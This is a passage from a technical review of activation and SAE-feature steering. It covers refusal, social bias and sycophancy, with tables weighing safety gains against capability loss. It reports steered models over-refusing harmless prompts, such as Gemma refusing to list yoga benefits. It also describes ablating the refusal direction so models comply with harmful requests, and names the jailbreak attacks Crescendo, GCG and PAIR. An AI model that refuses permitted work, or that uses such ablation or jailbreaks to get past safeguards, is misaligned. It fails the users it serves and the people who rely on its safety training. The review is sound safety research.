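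### Checking that the direction matters

A setting could pass all of these checks even if its vector had little to do with the behaviour. Raj's comparisons with random directions, matched on length and then on KL divergence, already count against explaining the effect by the size of the push or by general disturbance. His third control uses directions with shuffled labels, made by swapping the two answers in each original example pair with probability one half before averaging. This keeps the topic and format of the examples but removes the consistent contrast between showing the behaviour and not showing it.

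Shuffled directions also have little effect on average, but the CAA vector beats individual shuffled directions less consistently. At each of his 109 settings, Raj tried 20 directions of each kind. The CAA vector beats nearly all of the equal-length random directions at 105 settings, nearly all of the KL-matched ones at 92, and nearly all of the shuffled ones at only 79.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) explain in *SteerCheck* that shuffled directions can be so hard to beat because some are similar to the CAA vector itself. They steered Alibaba's Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and compared the CAA vector with 960 control directions, including 320 made with shuffled labels. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the CAA vector (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). All four shuffled directions that outperformed the CAA vector had a similarity above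 0.8.

In the extreme case where the difference within every example pair pointed the same way, swapping answers would change only the length and sign of the average. After rescaling, each shuffled direction would be either the CAA vector or its exact opposite, however many pairs were used. A vector may therefore fail to outperform its shuffled versions because some of them are close copies of it, which probably explains some of the 30 settings where Raj's vectors did not clearly win. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the similarities between a vector and its shuffled versions alongside the result, since calculating them requires no further model runs.

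Beating random directions is a fairly weak test, because a vector could pass it while pointing only roughly the right way. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, random directions had on average 26.5% of the CAA vector's effect, and control directions with a similarity of only about 0.3 to that vector had 73%. Direction still mattered, since reversing the CAA vector changed the effect from 4.2 to −3.9 on their scale.

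Raj chooses the vector's strength, or coefficient, for its behavioural gain and then matches the controls to it. Luo and colleagues first choose how much to disturb the model, measured as KL divergence on neutral prompts. They then set each direction's coefficient to produce that amount without looking at the effect on behaviour, so they can't tune the CAA vector more favourably than the controls. But they set no limit on capability loss, so their method can't find a usable range of strengths. It is better suited to checking a setting that a procedure like Raj's has already found.

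The most revealing test for safety work in *SteerCheck*, which uses no control directions, has two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user has the fact wrong and one in which the user has it right. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the vector improved the score when the user was wrong, so an evaluation with only mistaken users would have counted all four as successes. In three of them, however, it worsened the score when the user was right, which suggests that steering made the model more inclined to contradict users in general.

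The CAA vector for Qwen3-14B failed Luo and colleagues' full set of tests, which also requires a vector to outperform the controls on the questions where it works worst. They don't treat this as proof that the vector has no effect, because they don't know how sensitive that part of the test is. A failure means little unless some vector is known to pass, and a vector for continuing English text in French passed in both models.

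### Faults to look for in a published claim

Stricter testing can change the verdict on a steering method. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) found that CAA performed worse than earlier work had reported once the evaluation followed a common standard. Anyone reading a claim to have found a usable strength should look for these faults:

- The researchers tuned the coefficient on the test set. Yang and colleagues choose each method's strength on the same prompts that they use to evaluate it, and they acknowledge that this "may introduce some optimism". The bias is probably small in their case, because they pick one strength per method and average over as many as 500 concepts. It could be much larger in a paper that picks a strength for each behaviour from a few dozen questions.
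- They measured capability on one benchmark only. The benchmark that limits the strength varies by model in Raj's results. It is often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other three, so a paper that tested only MMLU could miss the most relevant loss. Yang and colleagues also find that the ranking of steering methods changes with the side effect they measure.
- There is no unsteered baseline. A steered MMLU score of 58% could be a loss of one point or of ten. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a useful check, which is to compare two samples from the same unchanged model and see how large a difference arises by chance.
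- They tested a single strength. One coefficient can't show where the window begins or ends.
- The margins of error are missing or too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The true errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones, enough to make many claims of a 1-point loss meaningless.
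- Steering favours one answer label whatever the question. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends plotting how often the model gives each label before and after steering, and checking that it still does well on tasks it could already do.
- The score moved but the answers did not. When Luo and colleagues tried their method on new factual claims, steering increased Qwen3-14B's average preference for the correct answer, but they could not show that it got more answers right.
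- Nobody checked the automated judge against people. Luo and colleagues had three people rate the models' written answers and compared the ratings with those of an AI judge. The judge scored 0.56 on a measure of agreement where they had required at least 0.80, so they treated its results as exploratory. The human ratings showed a clear improvement in DeepSeek-V2-Lite when the user was wrong, but not in Qwen3-14B, the only model that had passed the test with both kinds of user when they scored fixed answers.

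## Steering towards refusal

A capability budget like Raj's is measured in wrong answers on benchmarks. A model steered towards refusal can stay within that budget and still become much less useful by refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Over-refusal therefore needs its own limit. It can become a problem before any benchmark score falls, although in at least one model a benchmark score collapsed while over-refusal was still fairly low.

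### Extracting and adding the refusal direction

The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which tested 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Each model's chat template adds the same few tokens after every instruction. Arditi and colleagues record the activations at these tokens, where the model has read the whole request but not yet started its answer. At each layer and token position, they calculate the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

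This gives many candidate vectors per model, and they keep the one that performs best on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Adding the vector has to cause refusals and removing it has to prevent them, with as little other change to the model's behaviour as possible.

Adding the vector at its original length to every token position, at the layer it came from, makes models refuse harmless instructions they normally answer. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction makes the models comply with harmful requests.

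This strength is too high for safety work because the vector is as long as the distance between the average harmless request and the average harmful one. Adding it once moves an average harmless request to where the average harmful one was, so we would expect the model to refuse it. Steering also could not add much on plainly harmful requests, because the unsteered models already refused nearly all of them. It could help with harmful requests that a model fails to recognise, such as jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. A lower strength might be enough for these, but it would also affect harmless requests that look suspicious.

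### Refusal rates at increasing strength

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured this trade-off with 11 refusal directions. They took seven from prompts on dangerous, sensitive or dangerous-sounding subjects, such as crime, hate speech and professional advice. The other four came from requests that are incomplete, ambiguous, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were a person. The directions are quite different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so it seemed possible that some would cause less over-refusal than others.

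The most detailed results are for Gemma 2 9B on 200 prompts, split equally between harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, harmless prompts that it refused and harmless prompts that it answered. The unsteered model's mistakes therefore make up half of the test, far more than in normal use. A classifier called WildGuard judged whether each steered reply was a refusal. Each steering direction has length 1.

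The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts refused, for five of the directions.

| Source of the direction | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| General safety | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
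| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

Across all 11 directions, the gap between the refusal rate on harmful prompts and the over-refusal rate is 65 to 74 points at α = 10 and at most 10 points at α = 100, where the model refuses nearly everything. Most of the over-refusal appears after refusal of harmful prompts has levelled off. Raising α from 10 to 30 changes refusal of harmful prompts by −2 to +6 points but adds 14 to 53 points of over-refusal.

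Joad and colleagues describe the gap as widest at intermediate strengths, since the make-up of the test set puts both rates at 50% without steering. However, the lowest non-zero strength tested was α = 10, so the best setting may be lower still. Over-refusal at α = 10 is between 20% and 29%, even though they describe both rates as rising from 50%. Either weak steering corrected many mistaken refusals or the steered and unsteered figures aren't comparable. The increase from α = 10 upwards holds in both cases.

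Some directions reach high over-refusal at lower coefficients than others. At α = 60, the seven directions from dangerous or sensitive subjects cause 96 to 100% over-refusal, and the other four cause 47 to 71%. Those four aren't much better, because they mainly reach the same trade-off at a higher coefficient. For example, the crime direction at α = 30 and the direction for treating the model as a person at α = 60 both cause 66% over-refusal, and they refuse 98% and 100% of harmful prompts, respectively.

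The choice of direction has more effect on the wording of refusals. With the incomplete-requests direction at α = 100, Gemma mostly responds to harmful prompts by claiming not to understand them. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish these responses from objections on safety grounds.

Joad and colleagues also compared all 11 directions in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, at one strength per model. Over-refusal was at least 70% with every direction in Llama and at least 90% with ten of the 11 in Qwen. The same saturation therefore occurs in these models too, but finding the strength at which the gap is widest would require testing more than one.

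### Clamping a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped an SAE feature instead of adding a refusal direction. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the activations after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small open Microsoft model that had already undergone extensive safety training.

To find a feature to steer with, the researchers asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped these features to 12, one at a time, and tested the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, including jailbreaks. Only nine of the 52 features raised refusal of unsafe prompts by more than one point. This fits Anthropic's warning about judging a feature's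 effect by where it is active.

Feature 22373 had the largest effect. It raised refusal of unsafe prompts from about 58% to 97%, but it also raised refusal of safe prompts from 6% to 65%. Feature 20528 had the second-largest effect and was much more selective, with the model refusing 84% of unsafe prompts and 18% of safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues used feature 22373 in their main experiments, so their headline results show the side effects of the strongest feature they found.

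The main experiments use clamp values of 10 and 12, because the model's answers seldom changed at lower values. They include three tests not described so far:

- XSTest contains clearly unsafe prompts and safe ones with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process.
- Crescendo is an attack in which another model, here GPT-4o, starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful goal over as many as ten turns.
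- TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions.

| Measure | Unsteered | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Unsafe prompts refused, XSTest | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
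| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering helped most where safety training had left room for improvement. Phi-3 Mini already refused 90.5% of unsafe prompts on XSTest, so steering could add little there. On Wild Guard, clamping to 10 raised the refusal rate by 32 percentage points on unsafe prompts, but also by 35 points on safe ones.

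O'Brien and colleagues call a setting of 10 "an optimal balance", but it lowers MMLU by 10 points and GSM8K by more than 12, far more than even the 5-point drop that Raj allows. Going from 10 to 12 repeats the pattern seen in Gemma. Refusal of unsafe Wild Guard prompts rises by only another 5 points, while over-refusal rises by 28 and GSM8K accuracy falls by 34. However, the success rate of the multi-turn attacks drops by a further 10 points.

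### Why the benchmark scores fell

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals do not appear to explain its lower scores. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and the model picked answer C far more often than any other. Running the model with the SAE but without clamping lowered MMLU by only 2.3 points and slightly raised the other two scores, which indicates that the SAE itself was not the main cause of the decline.

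The first version of the paper, from November 2024, includes a control that amplifies a feature unrelated to safety, Feature 216. This feature was also active during the Molotov cocktail refusal, but amplifying it makes the model talk about Western philosophy whatever the question. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Benchmark accuracy fell about as much as with the refusal feature, and sometimes more.

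This suggests that the model's greater caution doesn't fully explain the lost accuracy. Holding any feature at a high value on every token may be enough to cause the loss, whatever the feature represents. O'Brien and colleagues likewise attribute the losses to their steering method rather than to a trade-off between safety and capability. But one extra feature is weak evidence, and unlike Raj's random directions, this control isn't matched for the size of the disturbance. Steering towards refusal may still cause some additional loss.

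In the search on 250 prompts, clamping the philosophy feature to 12 cut refusal of unsafe prompts from 58% to 34% and raised refusal of safe ones from 6% to 30%. A higher refusal rate on safe prompts therefore doesn't prove that the model has become more cautious, because some of the refusals may come from general disturbance.

If this interpretation is right, gentler steering could reduce the benchmark losses and some of the over-refusal. The rest of the over-refusal would remain, because the same steering affects both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. An operator could avoid much of it by steering only when an input appears harmful.

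### Which cost appears first

Steering can make Phi-3 Mini refuse more safe prompts before it lowers any benchmark score. In the revised version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues also multiplied the activation of feature 22373 instead of clamping it. A factor of 100 slightly increased refusals of safe prompts and left overall benchmark performance intact. MMLU accuracy dropped sharply only at factors above 500.

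The revised version also covers Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the order can differ. These are the results, in per cent, for the better of its two refusal features, with refusal rates measured on Wild Guard.

| Clamp | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| 1.0 | 67.5 | 5.4 | 66.8 | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| 1.5 | 72.8 | 6.9 | 65.6 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
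| 2.0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 76.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 59.1 | 64.6 | 60.7 |
| 3.0 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 7.1 |

At a clamp of 3, the model can hardly solve any mathematics problems, but it refuses only 16% of safe prompts. An operator who monitored only over-refusal would miss this loss of capability. Scores on the two multiple-choice benchmarks fall much less, so they would show only part of the loss.

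The strength an operator needs also depends on the attack. GCG is an automated attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Clamping features 22373 and 20528 in Phi-3 Mini to only 4 cut its success rate from 54% to 13%, with a loss of 3 points on MMLU and none on TruthfulQA or GSM8K. In PAIR, another model keeps rewriting the request until it works. Clamping feature 22373 to 4 reduced PAIR's success rate only from 91% to 87%, and clamping it to 10 reduced the rate to 41%. The same model may therefore have a clamping strength that works against GCG without much loss of capability, but none that does so against PAIR. The GCG result is also incomplete, because the comparison doesn't cover over-refusal.

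### Setting a window with two limits

For refusal, a steering strength is in the usable window only if it keeps over-refusal within a stated limit, in addition to achieving the required gain and not exceeding the capability budget.

Suppose an operator of the Llama model above wants refusal of unsafe prompts to rise by at least 10 points, refusal of safe prompts to rise by no more than 5, and no benchmark score to fall by more than 3. A clamp of 1.5 meets all three conditions on average. It raises refusal by 13 points on unsafe prompts and 3.8 on safe ones, and the largest benchmark loss is 2.4 points, on MMLU. A clamp of 2 fails because MMLU falls by 4.6 points and refusal of safe prompts rises by 5.4. Even if the operator allowed benchmark scores to fall by 5 points, it would still refuse too many safe prompts.

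Joad and colleagues' selection rule suits this target well. It is to use the smallest strength at which the model refuses at least 90% of harmful prompts while over-refusal stays below a chosen threshold. Raj's rule of taking the largest gain within the budget could lead an operator to accept a lot of extra over-refusal for the last point or two of benefit.

With a threshold of 30%, the smallest-strength rule gives α = 10 for ten of the 11 directions in Gemma. With the remaining direction, for requests beyond the model's abilities, the model refuses only 89% of harmful prompts at α = 10, and over-refusal already reaches 38% at α = 30, so none of the tested strengths qualifies. The same paper's main results use α = 100, where over-refusal is at least 93%. That strength is useful for comparing directions at saturation but unsuitable for deployment.

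The limit on over-refusal usually has to be strict because most requests are harmless. If 10 in every 1,000 requests were harmful (an invented figure), Llama at the 1.5 setting would refuse about one more harmful request and 38 more harmless ones. Clamping Phi-3 Mini to 10 would make it refuse about three more harmful requests and 343 more harmless ones. Over-refusal would probably rise less on real traffic, because some of Wild Guard's safe prompts imitate jailbreaks. Operators should therefore measure it on a sample of ordinary requests as well as on difficult ones.

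A strict limit on the rise in over-refusal also requires a large test set. If steering changed the outcome on 4% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, with as many new refusals as new answers, the margin of error on the change in over-refusal would be about 2.5 points. That is too wide to confirm that any rise was less than 2 points.

Copying a clamp value from another model is also risky. At a value of 3, Llama's GSM8K score collapsed, while Phi-3 Mini's answers seldom changed. The models in these refusal experiments all date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model, which works through a request at length before answering. Joad and colleagues do not claim that their results hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more, so an operator of a larger or newer model would have to measure both the safety and capability curves again.

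## Steering against social bias

Steering against social bias aims for a neutral point, so a strong enough push can overshoot, which is hardly possible when steering a model to refuse harmful requests. For example, a model steered away from stereotypes about older people could start blaming younger people whatever the question. BBQ's bias score can reveal this because it can be positive or negative. Overshooting may therefore limit how strongly a model can be steered against bias, even if its capabilities don't suffer.

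*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) points out that a model may be more biased on some inputs than on others, so adding the same vector to every input can correct some too much and others too little. Its method instead scales the vector to the amount of the bias direction present in each input, and a coefficient of −1 removes that direction. Another method, FairSteer, steers only when it detects bias. However, most studies that also measure capability steer every input alike, including the one in which Anthropic reported its "sweet spot".

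### The test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features, one at a time. Most relate to age, gender, race, disability, neutrality or politics, but the list also includes features for refusal, agreement and Asian food. Anthropic tested nine steering factors between −20 and 20, a range it describes as arbitrary.

Anthropic tested capabilities with MMLU and PubMedQA, which has questions on biomedical research. It measured bias with BBQ and a set of multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration.

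For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. PubMedQA gave a similar result. Anthropic presents these accuracies as charts and sets no limit on the acceptable loss, so the range is based on the shape of the curves. The study doesn't establish whether every feature would lose no more than, say, 3 points at a factor of 5.

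Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) shows how the text changes with steering. The researchers turned up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" and asked the model to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered six completions, five with a female pronoun and one with "he". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and then explained that nursing has historically been female-dominated but includes many men. At 12, it ignored the request and rambled about women in elementary school teaching.

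The answer at 5 is fluent, but most of it is about gender, which the user did not ask about. A multiple-choice test of medical or legal knowledge would not detect that change.

### What steering changed between −5 and 5

The table shows the main changes that Anthropic reports inside its range.

| Feature | Factor | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple perspectives and balance | 0 to 5 | Overall BBQ bias | about −3% |
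| | | Age bias | −17% |
| | | Disability bias | −7% |
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Gender bias | +10% |
| | | Age bias | +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | −5 to 5 | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| | | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −5 to 5 | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
| | | Anti-immigration answers | −25% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

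Anthropic doesn't say whether the BBQ changes are relative or in percentage points. For the political questions, it describes the same change both as a 25% decrease and as a drop from 25% to nearly zero, so those figures are in points, and the BBQ figures probably are too. If the age bias score had hypothetically started at 30%, a drop of 17 points would bring it to 13%, while a relative drop of 17% would bring it only to about 25%.

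The figures also have different baselines. Those for "Multiple perspectives and balance" compare the steered model with the unsteered one, which is the comparison an operator needs. Because the figures for "Gender bias awareness" compare one end of the steering range with the other, the change from the unsteered model is probably smaller than those figures.

"Multiple perspectives and balance" is the most promising feature in the study. Both it and a feature for neutrality and impartiality tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. BBQ accuracy held steady as the steering factor for the first feature rose, but the neutrality feature slightly lowered accuracy. It may do so by making the model answer "can't be determined" even when the context gives the answer, which would be similar to over-refusal.

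Other features had off-target effects as large as the intended ones. "Gender bias awareness" raised age bias by more than it raised gender bias. The pro-life feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the feature about immigrants taking jobs did. These changes all occurred within the range where MMLU accuracy held up, so an operator could keep capability loss within a set limit and still greatly change the model's answers on a subject that nobody meant to steer. Reducing one form of bias therefore requires measuring the others too.

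### Why a feature's label doesn't predict its effect

Turning up the "Gender bias awareness" feature raised the model's gender bias score, so an operator who relied on the label to make the model more careful about gender would have steered in the wrong direction. Because the label comes from the text on which the feature is active, it identifies only a topic. It doesn't show whether a model with more of that feature will avoid stereotypes, repeat them or simply mention gender more often. Anthropic suspects that the model overemphasised gender in its answers and that BBQ's scoring counted this as bias. The nurse example fits that explanation.

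A feature's label can also name the wrong topic. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated parts of Anthropic's earlier feature experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the letters "coff". When steered strongly against this feature, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" but never used the word "coffin". Two more features in other layers had exactly the same label, and all three had different effects when steered.

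A feature may affect more than its label describes, even when the label is accurate. The dictionary in Anthropic's study has about 34 million features, far more than there are numbers in an activation vector, so their directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Adding one feature's direction therefore also moves the activations along others. Directions for political positions that often occur together may overlap, which could explain the pro-life feature's effect on immigration answers. The link between the two issues may already exist in the model, since abortion prompts also shifted its immigration answers in Anthropic's preliminary test of prompting.

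Choosing a feature by its measured effect on the output is more reliable. Ronge and colleagues point to evidence for this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* switched features off and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A quick estimate of each feature's influence on the output matched the results much better than the strength of its activation did. For a bias feature, the equivalent would be to test it in both directions on a small set of BBQ questions before choosing a sign or a strength.

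### Does one range fit every feature?

Anthropic calls it surprising that all 29 features share a range. How surprising this is depends on the unit of the steering factor, which its post leaves unclear. The post describes steering as adding a constant in the feature's direction and refers to the earlier paper for details. In that paper, Templeton and colleagues clamp each feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation.

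If the factor is a multiple of this kind, a factor of 5 adds a longer vector for some features than for others, so it would be surprising if all 29 features started doing damage at the same factor. Similar damage is less surprising if the factor is a fixed length, because the added vectors were then equally long for every feature.

The figure of 20 seems more likely to be a multiple than a fixed push. Templeton and colleagues rescale activations so that their typical length is the square root of the number of entries in the vector. For a vector of 4,096 entries, as in Llama 2 7B, that is 64. Claude 3 Sonnet's size is not public, but if its vectors have at least that many entries, a fixed push of 20 would be less than a third of the typical length, which would probably not be enough to make the model unusable. In the Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting was about half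 the typical length.

The tested factors are also too far apart to show that the features share precise limits. Nine values over a range of 40 are five apart on average. If one feature started to damage the model at 6 and another at 9, both could appear harmless at 5 and harmful at the next value tested.

Ronge and colleagues found differences of this size, and larger ones, in Llama 3.1 8B. With a feature for the effects of coffee on health, the model named coffee as its favourite drink at a coefficient of 5 and hot tea at 6, and by 8 its grammar was breaking down. Other features had no visible influence until the coefficient reached 10 or more. These coefficients may not be in the same unit as Anthropic's factor, so only the variation between features is informative. The evidence comes from individual prompts and includes no capability benchmarks. Still, it makes it doubtful that a single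 range suits all features, at least for the strength needed to produce an effect.

The same researchers also object that MMLU accuracy would stay unchanged if a feature had little influence on the model. The political results rule out this explanation for several of the 29 features, but the study does not show that every feature did something useful between −5 and 5.

Sampling noise also makes the limits less certain. Anthropic estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question and attributes the fluctuations near a steering factor of zero to this noise. Noise could not cause the collapse in accuracy at high factors, but it could hide a small loss within the range. The overall reduction in BBQ bias, about 3%, is also small enough to need a margin of error.

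The steering applied to the user's question as well as the model's answer, so a wrong answer may mean that the model misread the question. Steering only the answer, which Anthropic suggests as a more precise method, could give a different range. All of the results also come from one layer, halfway through a single model released in March 2024.

### Later measurements in open models

Later work on bias gives little support for a universal range, partly because few studies both vary steering strength and measure capability. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) did both with Mistral 7B Instruct. They made a separate steering vector for each of eight BBQ categories, using 300 pairs of prompts per category. The prompts in each pair differed only in the answer letter, as in CAA. They tried coefficients from −2 to 2 at layers 13 and 14.

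Averaged over the eight vectors, BBQ accuracy peaked at a coefficient of 1.6, where it had risen by 13.6 points and MMLU accuracy had fallen by 3.8 points. The gain on BBQ shrank at higher coefficients, which Siddique and colleagues interpret as a sign that the vector had begun to damage the model's ability to answer questions. Their vectors have length 1, so this coefficient can't be compared directly with a factor of 5 in Claude 3 Sonnet.

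They then tested tuned vectors on unseen BBQ questions and on two other bias benchmarks. CLEAR-Bias uses jailbreak prompts to provoke stereotyped answers. StereoSet compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and its score also reflects general language ability. The bias scores here are averages over the categories tested, and higher is better in every row.

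| Benchmark | Unsteered | Steered | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy | 52.1 | 65.0 | +12.8 |
| CLEAR-Bias, non-stereotyped answers | 68.5 | 76.8 | +8.3 |
| StereoSet score | 70.6 | 71.6 | +1.1 |
| MMLU accuracy | 50.7 | 46.8 | −3.9 |

The gain is largest on the benchmark that supplied the examples for the vectors. It nearly disappears on StereoSet, where the score for religion fell from 87.6 to 83.5. The effect on BBQ ranges from about 7 points for religion to 27 for age.

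The MMLU loss would exceed a 3-point budget but not a 5-point one, and is about 15% of Mistral's margin over random guessing. A lower coefficient might bring the loss under 3 points, but with a smaller gain. Siddique and colleagues recommend adjusting the steering strength to suit the application.

Their main measure, BBQ accuracy, has a weakness, however, because it combines questions that the context leaves open with questions that it settles. In one of their examples, the police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the question is who was driving. Mistral answered David Li without steering and "Can't answer" with it. The steered answer is right, because the text doesn't name the driver. But a vector that just made the model choose "Can't answer" more often would also improve accuracy on the open questions, and reduce it on the others. The combined score could therefore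 rise even if the model became worse at using information in the context.

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) reports results for open and settled questions separately for Gemma 2 2B. Without relying on labels, the method selects SAE features whose activation during the model's answers correlates with answering correctly. It then adds these features at their average activation on correctly answered questions. The version that keeps only features that help in a validation test raised accuracy from 59.5% to 66.0% on open questions and from 75.4% to 76.5% on settled ones. So in this case, the model did not become better at withholding judgement by ignoring the evidence.

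Higher accuracy on the open BBQ questions may not mean that the model became less biased. When Cho and colleagues used features chosen for MMLU, accuracy on these questions rose to 64.0%, compared with 62.1% for features chosen on the questions themselves, so some of the gain may come from handling multiple-choice questions better in general. Features chosen for the open questions had mixed effects on capability, raising MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 53.9% but lowering accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, from 14.0% to 11.0%.

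The effect of this method also depends on whether features are added or subtracted. When the researchers subtracted features associated with wrong answers in many layers at once, accuracy on settled BBQ questions fell from 75% to 12%. Suppressing a feature that seems to cause mistakes can therefore be much more harmful than amplifying one associated with correct answers.

Cho and colleagues varied the steering strength only for refusal, not for bias, but the result is relevant to any range of acceptable strengths based on MMLU. At their standard strength, Gemma refused 60% of harmful requests, up from 46% without steering. At twice that strength, it refused only 7.5%, which they attribute to the model collapsing. Its MMLU accuracy was still 49.9%, 2.3 points below the unsteered model, so this strength would have been acceptable if the only requirement were that MMLU accuracy fall by no more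 than 3 points.

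## Steering against sycophancy and unwanted persona traits

How much an operator can gain by steering against a trait depends on how often the unsteered model shows it. Open models often give the sycophantic answer to two-option questions, so there is plenty of room for improvement. They seldom act "evil" in ordinary use, so studies of such traits mostly steer towards them, whereas safety work needs to steer away from them. Steering can also overshoot, as it can with social bias, and a model pushed too far from sycophancy may contradict users who are right.

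### The original sycophancy vector

Panickssery and colleagues built their 2023 sycophancy vector from 1,000 questions about politics and natural language processing (NLP) research. They tested adding and subtracting it on 50 other questions, and measured its effect on MMLU and TruthfulQA. GPT-4 scored the written answers out of 10, and the other rows show average probabilities.

| Measure | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
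|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answer, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sycophantic answer, Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy of written answers, 7B | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Correct MMLU answer, 13B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Correct TruthfulQA answer, 13B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

On the two-option questions, both subtracting and adding the vector made the sycophantic answer less likely. Only the written answers became less sycophantic when the vector was subtracted and more sycophantic when it was added. The unsteered model's written answers scored just 0.58 out of 10 for sycophancy, so subtracting the vector cut the score by more than half, but only by a third of a point.

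Panickssery and colleagues expected sycophancy to lower TruthfulQA scores, since a sycophantic model might repeat its users' misconceptions. Subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the score by 2 points, which they consider a small effect. Because the MMLU scores are probabilities, some of the 5-point loss may come from the model being less confident in answers it still got right.

They also tried larger coefficients, but the text got worse, so they kept to small ones. Their results therefore show a modest reduction in sycophancy at α = −1, but not how large the coefficient can get before the text suffers.

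### Using the vector on a different subject

A sycophancy vector might capture something about the subject of its examples as well as the tendency to agree. Raj tested this in 2026 by building separate vectors from the NLP and political questions, then using each on the other subject. Four models, two subjects and two signs gave 16 conditions. He kept the layers and coefficients his procedure chose under the 3-point capability budget.

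Steering moved sycophancy in the intended direction in 14 of the 16 conditions, and in nine of them the confidence interval excluded zero. Nine conditions also had a statistically supported gain on the vector's own subject. Among those, a median of 46.5% of the gain carried over.

That median conceals very large differences. The table shows the eight conditions that steer away from sycophancy, with gains in percentage points.

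| Model | Vector built from | Gain on the same subject | Gain on the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | NLP | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 | Politics | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | NLP | 26.4 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Politics | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Mistral | NLP | 3.7 | −2.6 |
| Mistral | Politics | −1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | NLP | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | Politics | 5.8 | 1.0 |

The Llama 2 vector built from NLP questions lost nearly all of its effect on political questions. The equivalent Mistral vector made the model slightly more sycophantic about politics, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. An operator who tested the Mistral vector only on NLP questions would have seen an improvement and could have released a model that agreed more readily with users' political opinions.

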